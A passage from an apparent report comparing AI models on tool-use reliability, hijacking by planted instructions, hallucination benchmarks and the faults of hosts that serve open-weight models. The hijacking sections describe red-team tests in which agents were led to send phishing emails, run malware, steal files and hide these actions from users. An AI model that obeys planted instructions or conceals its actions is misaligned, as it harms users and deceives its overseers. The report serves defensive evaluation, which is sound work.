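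The kind of fault mattered more. On average, the models solved 58% of tasks where only the result's format had changed, but about 26% of those where software had altered or dropped their arguments. Altered or dropped arguments are also more dangerous, because the agent may act on the result of a request it didn't make. Longer tasks were usually harder too. The success rate of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 fell from 49.0% on tasks with up to three tools to 33.5% on those with five or more.

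Most failures happened because the models did not recognise what was wrong. On a sample of 200 tasks with five models, a short description of the fault after a failed attempt raised success by 25 to 36 points, while ten extra rounds without a description raised it by 4 to 12. Deployers can provide similar help without changing models by making their tools report clearly when they return incomplete, stale or converted data.

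### Measuring agent hijacking

Testers report hijacking results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that make the model do what the attacker wants. This rate depends heavily on how good the attacks are, how many tries the attacker gets and which action the attacker wants.

CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, shows how much more often hijacking attacks can succeed when they are developed for a specific model. The agency used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces from researchers at ETH Zurich, to attack an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Attacks that CAISI and UK AISI developed for that model succeeded 81% of the time, on tasks they had not used during development.

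Repeating attacks also raised the average success rate across five malicious tasks, from 57% on one try to 80% within 25 tries. Some of the tasks were much harder to provoke than others, which kept the average below the nearly 100% expected if every try on every task had an independent 57% chance.

An average hijacking rate also doesn't show how severe the attacks are. CAISI's five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's files, so an agent with a low average could still be vulnerable to the worst of them. Running a malicious script was among the attacks that succeeded more often, and it was also among the most damaging because it can give the attacker a foothold for further attacks.

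### The 2026 competition

The largest public comparison of models comes from the competition that CAISI helped to analyse. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded in 8,648, or about 3%. The security company Gray Swan ran the competition over three weeks, with prizes totalling $40,000.

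Each scenario gave the agent an ordinary job, such as triaging email or reviewing code, and let the participant write one part of the data the agent would read. An attempt usually counted as a success only if the agent carried out a specific harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final answer.

The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 4.8% for the open-weight Kimi K2. The four open-weight models, from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and Moonshot, were generally more vulnerable than the Claude and GPT models, but the most vulnerable model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is proprietary.

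Requiring concealment lowers the rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its final answer hid the action in roughly half of those cases. Claude Opus 4.5 carried out the action in about 2% of attempts.

Results also varied by type of agent, with attacks succeeding in 4.8% of attempts against agents that used tools such as email and shopping services, 3.1% against agents that operated a computer screen and 2.5% against coding agents. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 16.2% of the time in computer use, which accounts for much of its poor overall result. Claude Opus 4.5 was also most vulnerable in computer use, at 1.1%.

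#### Uneven effort and different settings

Participants chose which models to attack, so the models did not all face the same test. Gemini 2.5 Pro received 19,600 attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 received 12,000. Attack success rates account for the number of attempts but not for the attackers' skill, and a few skilled participants produced a large share of the successes. Participants could also adapt a working attack for other scenarios and models, which raises the attack success rates for the models on which it worked.

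The organisers limited some of these problems by hiding the models' names, showing each participant the models in a different order and removing exact duplicates. Most models faced 130 to 160 different attackers, and the researchers found no clear link between that number and the attack success rate. They conclude that the ranking mostly reflects differences between the models themselves. That seems right for the gap between 0.5% and 8.5%, but small differences in the middle of the ranking are less reliable.

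Many of the models can also reason step by step before acting, which vendors call thinking. The organisers turned this off where they could, to be fair to models without it, but left it on for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5. In a later test of Kimi K2, attacks succeeded 30% of the time with thinking and 35% without. If thinking helps other models as well, Gemini 2.5 Pro came last despite an advantage, and some models tested without thinking would do better in ordinary use.

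The organisers also asked vendors to switch off any filters around their models. Participants could see the agent's conversation and the exact action they had to make it take, so they knew more than real attackers do. The rates are useful for comparing models, but they do not estimate how often real agents are hijacked.

Anthropic, whose models ranked first, proposed the competition and advised on its design. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon also helped develop the scenarios. Hiding the names protected against bias among participants, but the scenarios could still have happened to resemble one sponsor's safety training.

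#### Running the same attacks on every model

The researchers reran a sample of 2,679 successful attacks against all 13 models and two others to compare them on equal terms. They used only 2,449 of these attacks on models that could not process images.

| Model | Type | Attacks that succeeded in the rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Proprietary | 2.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (not in the competition) | Proprietary | 16% |
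| Kimi K2, with thinking | Open | 30% |
| Kimi K2, without thinking (not in the competition) | Open | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Proprietary | 45% |
| Amazon Nova 1 Premier | Proprietary | 51% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | Open | 53% |

These rates are much higher because the sample contains only attacks that had already worked on at least one model. The gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open models disappeared, and an open model ranked last, just behind a proprietary one.

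The rerun has its own bias, since most of its attacks came from successes against weaker models, and those rarely worked on stronger ones. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. A deployer of a weaker model is therefore exposed to attacks developed against stronger ones.

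### Newer proprietary models

Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.5% of the time in the competition, but more often in another Gray Swan benchmark that used only very strong attacks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did worse, with attack success rates as high as 92%.

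By July 2026 the best results were much lower. Schneier (2026) reproduced the following figures for proprietary models in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*.

| Model | Attack success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Meta Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
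| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

The least resistant model was about 22 times as likely to be hijacked as the most resistant one, so a buyer who knows only that a model is proprietary knows very little about this risk. The comparison includes no open-weight model, and the 2025 and 2026 tests differed too much to measure progress precisely.

OpenAI's own tests rank its three GPT-5.6 models in the opposite order. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks through tools and outside content succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. The differences between the models are small in this test and large in the other. A deployer choosing between Sol and the smaller Luna would reach opposite conclusions from the two tests, which is a good reason to test both models with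 the tools and data that its own agent will use.

### DeepSeek and GLM-5.2

CAISI compared Chinese open-weight models with leading American ones in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) and in the agency's assessment of GLM-5.2 (July 2026).

In 2025, CAISI tested three DeepSeek models against GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as agents based on US frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In simulation, the R1-0528 agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

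A ratio of 12 to 1 could come from success rates of 12% and 1% or of 60% and 5%, so it doesn't show how often the attacks worked. The announcement also had a political purpose, with the US commerce secretary declaring that American AI "dominates". But the competition found a gap in the same direction. Attackers beat DeepSeek V3.1 in every scenario they could try on it and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37.

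CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 was more favourable to an open model. CAISI put each model in a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents, and tried 31 publicly available attacks. For each combination of model, malicious task and document type, it chose the most effective attack on one set of scenarios, then measured that attack's success on another set. None of the attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

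CAISI then used an automated system that repeatedly searched for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than the other open-weight models but fewer than the American proprietary ones. This test covered only one malicious task and one route of attack, with five runs per model, so CAISI says only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models. As in the tests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, good results against known attacks did not reliably predict how the model would do against new ones.

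CAISI tested the proprietary American models with their vendors' safeguards switched on, as customers get them, and the open models without added safeguards, as deployers get them by downloading the weights. This fairly compares what each buyer receives on the first day, but it can't separate a model's robustness from that of its vendor's filters. A deployer of an open model can add its own filters and permission limits.

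There is less evidence about newer open models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measured how well Kimi K3 can attack other systems. It did not test whether attackers can hijack the model, and skill at attacking other systems is not evidence that a model can resist attacks itself.

### Openness, capability or training

Three explanations for the differences in robustness are possible, and the evidence against two of them is stronger than the evidence for the third.

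Open models have been weaker on average than those of Anthropic and OpenAI in each comparison that included both groups, but openness alone cannot be the cause. The proprietary Gemini 2.5 Pro and Nova 1 Premier rank beside the weakest open models, and proprietary models in 2026 differed by a factor of 22.

General capability also explains little about how easily a model is hijacked. Dziemian and colleagues compared the success rate of attacks with each model's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. More capable models were slightly harder to hijack, but the correlation (−0.31 across 13 models) could be due to chance (p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score about 85% on that test, yet attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often. Larger models are often more robust than smaller ones from the same company. In the Claude 4.5 family, for example, attacks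 succeeded 1.3% of the time against Haiku and 0.5% against Opus. But in OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6, the larger model did slightly worse.

Dziemian and colleagues therefore attribute most of the difference to each developer's training methods. This would explain why models from the same company cluster together, and why Gemini 3 Pro did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro though both are proprietary. It is still an inference, because nobody in the competition compared versions of the same model trained in different ways. Gemini 3 Pro also had an easier test, since participants never had the chance to tailor attacks to it.

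Meta trained SecAlign 70B, one of the open models in the competition, specifically to resist planted instructions. Attacks still succeeded more often against it than against the Claude and GPT models.

If training is the main cause, an open model can in principle be as robust as a proprietary one, and GLM-5.2 suggests that the gap can narrow. But developers do not all have the same attack data to train on. Gray Swan gave participating AI companies the attacks on their own models and on the open ones. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba were not among these companies, although Gray Swan published 95 of the attacks on Alibaba's Qwen for anyone to use.

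Open weights also give attackers an advantage that training cannot remove. Attackers can practice hijacking an agent on a private copy of its model as often as they like, with no vendor to notice the failed attempts or block their account. The results for repeated attempts suggest that this could matter a good deal, but the competition could not measure the effect because participants attacked open and proprietary models through the same website.

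## False statements and failures to admit ignorance

A model can cause a security failure without calling any tool if someone acts on a false answer. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. A registry lookup can catch invented package names, but most other hallucinations are harder to check.

Testers measure three abilities that affect how often a model misleads people.

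| Ability | Example at the imaginary online shop | Where it matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Recall without sources | An employee asks which versions of the web server still get security fixes | Chat assistants and coding tools that cannot search |
| Faithfulness to a supplied document | The assistant summarises a 40-page security audit | Summaries, contract review and support bots that answer from a manual |
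| Abstention, or declining to answer when unsure | A customer asks about a case that the returns policy does not cover | Products whose answers nobody checks before acting on them |

### How AA-Omniscience scores a model

AA-Omniscience, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures recall and abstention together. The original version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative publications and removed ambiguous ones. The model gets no documents or tools, and is told in the prompt to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

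A second model grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heat content of coke, and the right answer is 24.8. A reply of 25 counts as partially correct and 28.0 as incorrect.

If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, then:

- accuracy = c ÷ (c + p + i + a)
- hallucination rate = i ÷ (p + i + a)
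- index = 100 × (c − i) ÷ (c + p + i + a)

The index runs from −100 to 100, and a model that never answered would score 0. Only three of the 36 models in the 2025 paper scored higher than that, led by Claude 4.1 Opus with 4.8.

Suppose two models each face 100 questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 | 30 |
| Incorrect | 40 | 21 |
| Not attempted | 10 | 49 |
| Hallucination rate | 40 ÷ 50 = 80% | 21 ÷ 70 = 30% |
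| Index | 10 | 9 |
| Share of attempted answers that are wrong | 40 ÷ 90 = 44% | 21 ÷ 51 = 41% |

The indexes are almost equal, but Model A makes nearly twice as many false statements because it gives many more answers. An answer from either model is about equally likely to be false. The last row is included because an 80% hallucination rate is often misread as meaning that 80% of a model's answers are wrong.

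The index also penalizes a wrong answer as much as it rewards a right one. If the penalty were three times the reward, Model A would score 50 − 120 = −70 and Model B would score 30 − 63 = −33. If the penalty is k times the reward, a model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds k ÷ (k + 1), which is 50% for k = 1 and 75% for k = 3. Deployers that use a model for security advice should therefore choose their own k.

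Real models differ in the same way. In the 2025 results, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had 39% accuracy and an 81% hallucination rate, while the smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku had 16% and 26%. Their indexes work out to about −10 and −6, but GPT-5 answered about 49 questions in 100 incorrectly and Claude 4.5 Haiku about 22.

### Open and proprietary results in 2026

Proprietary models clearly led open-weight ones in April 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gives index scores of 33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 26 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 20 for GPT-5.5. The three leading open models, all in reasoning mode, scored 6 (Kimi K2.6), 4 (Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro) and −10 (DeepSeek V4 Pro).

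Kimi K3 scored 18 on AA-Omniscience at its launch in July, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Proprietary models improved too, and by about September, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* showed GPT-6 Astra in the lead with 44 at its high setting, 26 points ahead of Kimi K3.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced its AA-Omniscience test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm removed questions that had become too easy, along with the 600 it had published, and added new ones. Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable. In early December, the firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first. Its *Kimi K3* gives results for that model at its low reasoning setting.

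| Model and setting | Type | Version | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Index | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6, reasoning | Open | Original | 33% | 39% | 6 | about 27 |
| Kimi K3, at launch | Open | Original | 46% | 51% | 18 | about 28 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, maximum | Proprietary | Original | 67% | about 73% | 43 | about 24 |
| Kimi K3, low | Open | 1.1 | 42% | 77% | about −2 | about 44 |
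| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | Proprietary | 1.1 | 79% | about 57% | 67 | about 12 |

Kimi K3 scored three times as high as Kimi K2.6 on the index but made about as many false statements, because it knew more and also guessed more often. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 25 points higher than Kimi K3 on the original test but gave only about four fewer wrong answers per 100 questions. Most of the 25-point gap came from how much the models knew. Figures marked "about" were calculated from the published ones.

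The December gap in wrong answers is far larger, at about 32 per 100 questions, but it compares Kimi K3 at a low setting with a proprietary model at its maximum. Claude Fable 5.2 lost only three points between its maximum and high settings, but that is little evidence of how much Kimi K3 loses at low. Moonshot has also released Kimi K3.1 Pro since then. The gap between the best open and proprietary models is therefore probably smaller than 32 per 100.

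The Claude results also come from a service that uses more than one model. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5, the service passed 9% of the questions to Claude Opus 4.8. Buyers get the same arrangement, but it makes the score a poor measure of Fable 5 alone.

Proprietary models also had the lowest hallucination rates in December, with Gemini 4 Carbon (medium setting) and Gemini 4 Argon (high) both at 4%. Each therefore answered at most about 4% of all questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon's index was no higher than 64, so it must have failed to give a fully correct answer to about a third of the questions. It may still be a better choice than Claude Fable 5.2 for a deployer that fears false statements more than unanswered questions.

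### Model size and the tendency to guess

Larger open-weight models tend to recall more facts but are not always more reliable. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek R1 had the highest accuracy among open models. Yet Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored higher on the benchmark's index than the larger Kimi K2 models because it guessed less, with a hallucination rate of 51%.

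Very small models have some of the lowest hallucination rates. MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest on the original test, at 1%, meaning it abstained or gave a partial answer on 99% of the questions it did not get right. LFM3-1.7B had the third lowest on version 1.1, at 8%. Such models are of little use as sources of facts, but they could work well in a product that looks everything up.

The tendency to guess seems to depend more on each developer's training than on whether the weights are open. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 39% for Kimi K2.6, down from 65% for Kimi K2.5 and close to the 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 and the 34% for MiniMax-M2.7, another open model. The rate then rose to 51% in Kimi K3. It also rose in Anthropic's models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* gives 50% for Claude Opus 5, which answers more often when it is unsure.

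Jackson and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, attribute guessing to the way most benchmarks are scored. When a test counts only correct answers, a model can earn points by guessing but not by abstaining, so developers who train for high scores also train their models to guess. Deployers can partly remedy this by instructing the model to abstain when unsure. AA-Omniscience already includes such an instruction, so a product without one may produce more false answers than these rates suggest.

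### Faithfulness to documents

A model that recalls few facts may still summarise a contract correctly, so a ranking on AA-Omniscience may not apply to work with documents. HKU Business School's *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models* covers both factual accuracy and faithfulness. It ranks OpenAI's GPT-5 series and Anthropic's Claude series ahead overall and finds the DeepSeek series relatively weak.

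Models rank in broadly the same order in the HKU comparison as in AA-Omniscience, but individual models change places. GPT-5 did well in the HKU comparison despite its 81% hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience. The agreement between the two rankings is also weak evidence about faithfulness, because the overall result combines faithfulness with factual accuracy. DeepSeek is only one family of open models, and the GPT-5 series has several successors.

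Three tests that Artificial Analysis ran in 2026 come closer to what a deployer needs. Every model gets the same documents, but the definition of failure differs between tests.

| Test | Material | What a model must do | Kimi K3's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP.pdf | 100 tasks on 4,592 pages of professional documents | Meet every criterion for the task | 22.0% |
| MLCR-AA | 60 questions about long medical records | Answer completely, without contradicting the record | 21.7% |
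| Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 | 120 legal tasks | Meet every criterion, with no material hallucination | 5.3% |

In GDP.pdf, the grading model is given the answer and the criterion but not the document, so it can miss a fabricated detail that no criterion mentions. The legal test checks the work against the source documents and gives no credit for work with a serious fabrication, even if the rest is perfect. That makes it the best of the three for measuring faithfulness. However, a model can also fail it by leaving something out, so Kimi K3's 5.3% does not mean that 95% of its legal work contained fabrications.

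These scores cover only one open model, so they don't measure a gap. Comparisons on GDP.pdf need particular care because Artificial Analysis sends page images to models that accept them and only extracted text to the rest. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3* lists text as that open model's only input, so the model would not see the charts and layouts that an image-reading competitor can. Lacking image input is a disadvantage for a deployer with scanned documents, but it is not unfaithfulness.

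### From a false answer to a security failure

False answers can lead to security failures. Suppose a researcher announces a flaw in the software that runs the imaginary online shop.

- **Invented vulnerability details:** An administrator asks which version fixes the flaw. The model names a version that is still vulnerable, and the shop installs it and closes the ticket.
- **Wrong configuration advice:** The administrator asks how to make the folder of customer invoices private. The model recommends a setting that existed only in an older release. The software ignores it, and the folder stays public.
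- **False assurance:** A programmer asks whether the login function is safe. The model says yes, and nobody else reviews it.

False assurance may be the most damaging of these because it removes a check that might have caught the original error. Blain and Noiseux found some direct evidence of false assurance when models asked to review their own flawed programs missed about a fifth of them.

The link between AA-Omniscience scores and this kind of harm is an inference. Artificial Analysis publishes scores by domain and, within software engineering, by programming language, but not for security advice. A model that often misstates dates or legal provisions may well misstate version numbers too, though its developer may have trained it more heavily on security material. The benchmark's questions are deliberately difficult, so models probably get everyday questions wrong less often than its error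 rates suggest.

A deployer can test the link itself by turning its own resolved security tickets into questions with known answers. It should also include questions about vulnerability numbers that do not exist, where the only right answer is that the model cannot find or confirm them. By grading the replies in the four AA-Omniscience categories, the deployer can calculate an accuracy, a hallucination rate and an index for each model it is considering.

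### How retrieval changes the comparison

Many products search a set of documents and add the results to the prompt, which reduces the importance of recall and increases that of faithfulness. Suppose the search finds the right document for a share r of questions, the model answers those faithfully with probability f, and it otherwise relies on memory and gives a wrong answer with probability w. The share of wrong answers is then

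r × (1 − f) + (1 − r) × w

The next table takes w from the December results for Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5.2. The values of r and f are invented.

| | Kimi K3 (low) | Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum) |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 44% | 12% |
| r = 90%, f = 97% for both | 2.7 + 4.4 = 7.1% | 2.7 + 1.2 = 3.9% |
| As above, but f = 93% for Claude Fable 5.2 | 7.1% | 6.3 + 1.2 = 7.5% |

Retrieval shrinks the gap from 32 points to about 3, and a four-point difference in faithfulness is enough to reverse the ranking. A deployer that relies on retrieval should therefore give more weight to a test on its own documents than to AA-Omniscience. The deployer can shrink the gap further by having the software reply that it found nothing when a search fails, instead of letting the model answer from memory.

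Recall still matters when the model writes its own search queries. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a question about MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard for connecting models to tools. A model that expands the acronym to "Multi Client Persistence" will search for the wrong thing. Abstention also matters, because a model that overestimates its knowledge may not search at all. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with modest knowledge and low hallucination rates, such as Claude 4.5 Haiku and the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, may suit products that look facts up.

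Retrieval also exposes the model to text that attackers can write. Deployers who add web search to make up for an open model's weaker recall should therefore test how well the model resists instructions planted in search results.

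## Testing the model as it is actually served

A published error rate describes a model running on one set-up. A deployer sends its requests to an endpoint, which is one provider's running copy of a model, with its own numerical precision, software and settings. Two endpoints serving the same open-weight model can have different error rates. Proprietary models also run on endpoints, but their customers can see far less of how those endpoints are set up.

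### What a host can change

The software that serves a model, called an inference engine, performs several steps that are not part of the model's weights. It uses a chat template to combine the conversation and the list of tools into one text, in the format used in the model's training. It runs the model at the numerical precision the host chose and picks each token from the resulting probabilities. A parser then searches the finished text for tool calls and converts them into requests that other software can run.

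| Part | What the host decides | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Whether to store the weights in 16, 8 or 4 bits | Accuracy falls |
| Chat template | How to mark who is speaking and describe the tools | The model continues the user's message instead of answering it |
| Tool-call parser | How to recognise a call | A correct call arrives as plain text, and nothing runs |
| Output constraints | Whether to block tokens that break a required format | The model calls a tool that the deployer did not offer |
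| Sampling settings | Temperature, penalties for repetition, and whether the model reasons first | Answers get worse or change character |

In *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model*, Tang and Zheng (2026) sent the same kind of tool request to four server programs. Ollama rejected it for two small open models, Phi-3 and Gemma 3, without running them, while llama.cpp ran the same files and returned an answer. With default settings, vLLM refused the request, and SGLang accepted it but returned the tool call as plain text. The test software logged Ollama's rejections as turns in which the model made no call, so a careless analyst would have scored both models at 0%.

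Differences remain even when every program accepts the request. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five open models on five server programs and a reference program, with the same weights, hardware and prompts. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 78.5% on school mathematics problems in the reference program and 61.9% in Ollama. Two of Ollama's defaults explained most of the gap. Removing an extra start-of-text marker raised the score by 7.4 points, and switching off a penalty for repeated tokens raised it by 11.7.

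The effect depends on the model. On the same problems, Qwen3 30B's scores differed by only 0.09 points across the six programs. In 19 of 20 combinations of program and benchmark, the five models ranked in the same order as in the reference program, so a bad set-up is most likely to mislead someone choosing between two similar models. It can also bias a comparison of open and proprietary models if the tester runs the open ones on default settings and the proprietary ones through their vendors' services.

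### Kimi K2 on vLLM

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's attempt to match Moonshot's own service for Kimi K2, using 4,000 test requests. Moonshot's service made 1,286 tool calls, all of which fitted the schema, the declared format of each tool's arguments. The same model on vLLM made 248 calls, of which 218 were valid. The engineer found three faults.

1. **The prompt stopped too early.** It should have ended with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Moonshot's template had an option for adding this marker but did not declare it by name, and vLLM, as a security measure, passes on only declared options. Without the marker, the model carried on the user's text instead of replying. This fault caused most of the failures, and Moonshot fixed it by declaring the option.
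2. **Empty messages turned into code.** An assistant message that contains only a tool call has no text. vLLM converted the empty text into a small data structure, which the template then printed into the prompt as if someone had written it. Moonshot rewrote the template to handle both forms.
3. **The parser was too strict.** Kimi K2 labels its calls in the form "functions.search:2". If the conversation contained labels from another system, such as "search:0", the model sometimes copied that style. The parser expected a full stop in the label, failed when there was none, and discarded the whole call. Moonshot's service avoids this by renaming old labels before the model reads them.

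After the fixes, the model on vLLM made 1,325 calls, of which 1,007, or 76%, were valid. (The text of vLLM's post gives slightly lower counts than its table, but Moonshot's published results match the table.)

The engineer found that some of the remaining errors came from the model calling tools that the current request did not include, such as an image generator mentioned earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's service has a component, the Enforcer, to prevent this. As the model writes a call, the Enforcer blocks any token that could not lead to the name of a tool in the request, much as the approved-list method blocks invented package names. vLLM had no equivalent at the time.

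An undeclared call can be a security problem. If the online shop offers its refund tool only in conversations with staff, but its software runs any tool the model names, a customer's conversation could trigger a refund. The shop should reject calls to tools it did not offer in that request, whatever the host promises.

Constraints also have drawbacks. When Tang and Zheng forced nine small models to write a call in a fixed format, each model did so in all eight trials. But the weaker models, which had to make a call on every turn, could never finish, and the researchers stopped one after 869 turns. A constraint should therefore still let the model answer in plain text.

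### Moonshot's vendor verifier

Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* is a public test for companies that host Kimi K2. It sends each host the same 4,000 requests and compares the answers with those of Moonshot's service on two measures.

- **Schema accuracy** is the share of tool calls that fit the declared format.
- **Trigger similarity** shows whether the host's copy calls tools on the same requests as Moonshot's. It is the F1 score, 2PR ÷ (P + R). P is the share of the host's calls that Moonshot's service also made, and R is the share of Moonshot's calls that the host also made.

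After the fixes, vLLM had a precision of 82% and a recall of 85%, for an F1 score of 83.6%. That was almost as good as possible. Because of random sampling, Moonshot's own service averages only 84% when it repeats the test. Moonshot therefore accepts any F1 score above 80% for this version of the model, and above 73% for K2 Thinking, whose results vary more.

The next table gives the schema accuracy of selected hosts and server programs on 15 November 2025, with the trigger similarity of those that fell below the threshold.

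| Host or program | Kimi K2 0905 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 100% | 100% |
| Fireworks | 100% | 100% |
| SiliconFlow | 99.8% | 99.0% |
| DeepInfra | 100% | 86.9% |
| NovitaAI | 100% | 96.5% (similarity 72.2%) |
| Chutes | 96.7% | 83.1% (similarity 68.1%) |
| vLLM | 76.0% | 87.2% |
| SGLang | 73.1% | 95.5% |
| Together | 72.0% | 84.6% |
| Groq | 100% (similarity 69.5%) | – |
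| Nebius | 84.5% (similarity 50.6%) | – |

A host that does well on one model may do badly on another, as DeepInfra's scores show. All of Groq's calls were well formed, so it would have passed a test of format alone, but it failed because it made too many calls on the wrong requests. Together and three other hosts scored about 72% on K2 0905, close to the scores of unmodified vLLM and SGLang, which suggests that these hosts had nothing like the Enforcer.

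The figures are a year old, and hosts may have fixed these faults since. Moonshot also competes with the hosts it grades, and trigger similarity measures agreement with Moonshot's service rather than correctness. But anyone can rerun the test, since Moonshot has published half of the requests and EvalScope's *k2 verifier* packages the K2 Thinking set for testing any host.

Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* introduced a broader verifier alongside Kimi K2.6 to replace the earlier one. The new verifier first checks that the host enforces the right sampling settings, because wrong settings had caused many of the poor scores users reported. It then tests image reading, long mathematical answers, tool calls and coding. The long answers expose memory faults and damage from quantization that short tests miss. A full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors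 each.

### Audits of hosts

Moonshot's verifier covers one family of models. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 78 endpoints, including 19 that served OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B. Those 19 scored between 80.5% and 86.2% on short programming tasks and between 41.5% and 51.0% on AIME 2025, a mathematics contest.

Precision accounted for much of the spread. Six of the endpoints used 8-bit weights or carried a label such as "Turbo". On average, they scored 5.5 points lower on a set of 500 mathematics problems, and 9 points lower on AIME, than the 13 endpoints the researchers classed as 16-bit. The result on the larger set is more reliable, because AIME has only 30 problems and the paper gives two different figures for the widest AIME gap.

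A host might also serve a different model. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) tests for this by asking for one-word answers to 96 requests such as "Name a sound". Each model's answers follow a stable pattern, so 40 answers are enough to identify the right model out of 94 in 92.5% of cases. In October 2026, Parikh tested 96 endpoints of 13 open models on OpenRouter for $7.20, and 92 of the endpoints matched the advertised model.

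One of the four exceptions, sold as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, was almost certainly Google's Gemma 4. It gave Gemma's answers and usually called itself Gemma, and its billed token counts matched Gemma's exactly. The host replied that it was serving Meta's official 8-bit release but did not explain the token counts, and the endpoint was no longer on OpenRouter by 20 October. Another exception behaved like Kimi K2.5 with reasoning switched off, and the other two remain unexplained. On the day of the audit, four of ten Maverick requests that let OpenRouter choose the host came back with Gemma's token counts, so a deployer who lets OpenRouter choose can get the wrong model.

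A matching endpoint may still differ from others in ways that affect reliability. Parikh found that 18 of the 92 differed significantly from other hosts of the same model. For example, DeepSeek V4 Flash reasoned before answering on nearly every call at 11 of its 15 endpoints, but never did so at three.

#### False accusations

A difference in output does not prove that a host has swapped the model. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao et al., 2026) cites an earlier audit in which 11 of 31 endpoints for Llama models gave answers that differed statistically from those of a reference copy. But hosts often add their own instructions before the customer's text, which changes the wording of the answers without changing the weights. When Wang and colleagues added these instructions to honest copies, two tests based on wording wrongly rejected them 67% and 53% of the time.

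One test compares models by their actions. It offers a model several tools that do the same job, such as three calendar services, and records which one the model picks over many trials. The test distinguished all 630 pairs of different models, but wrongly flagged genuine copies as different 7% of the time.

### Quantization

Serving a model at lower precision saves memory and money, but hosts do not always disclose it. The effect on accuracy ranges from slight to severe. The 8-bit copies of gpt-oss-120B lost several points on mathematics. Haque and colleagues found that invented package names often rose steeply at 4 bits. They also report that, among the real packages that small coding models recommended, the share with known vulnerabilities rises as precision falls. At 8 bits, though, that share hardly changed. For the smallest model, it fell from 12.5% to 12.2% on questions from Stack Overflow.

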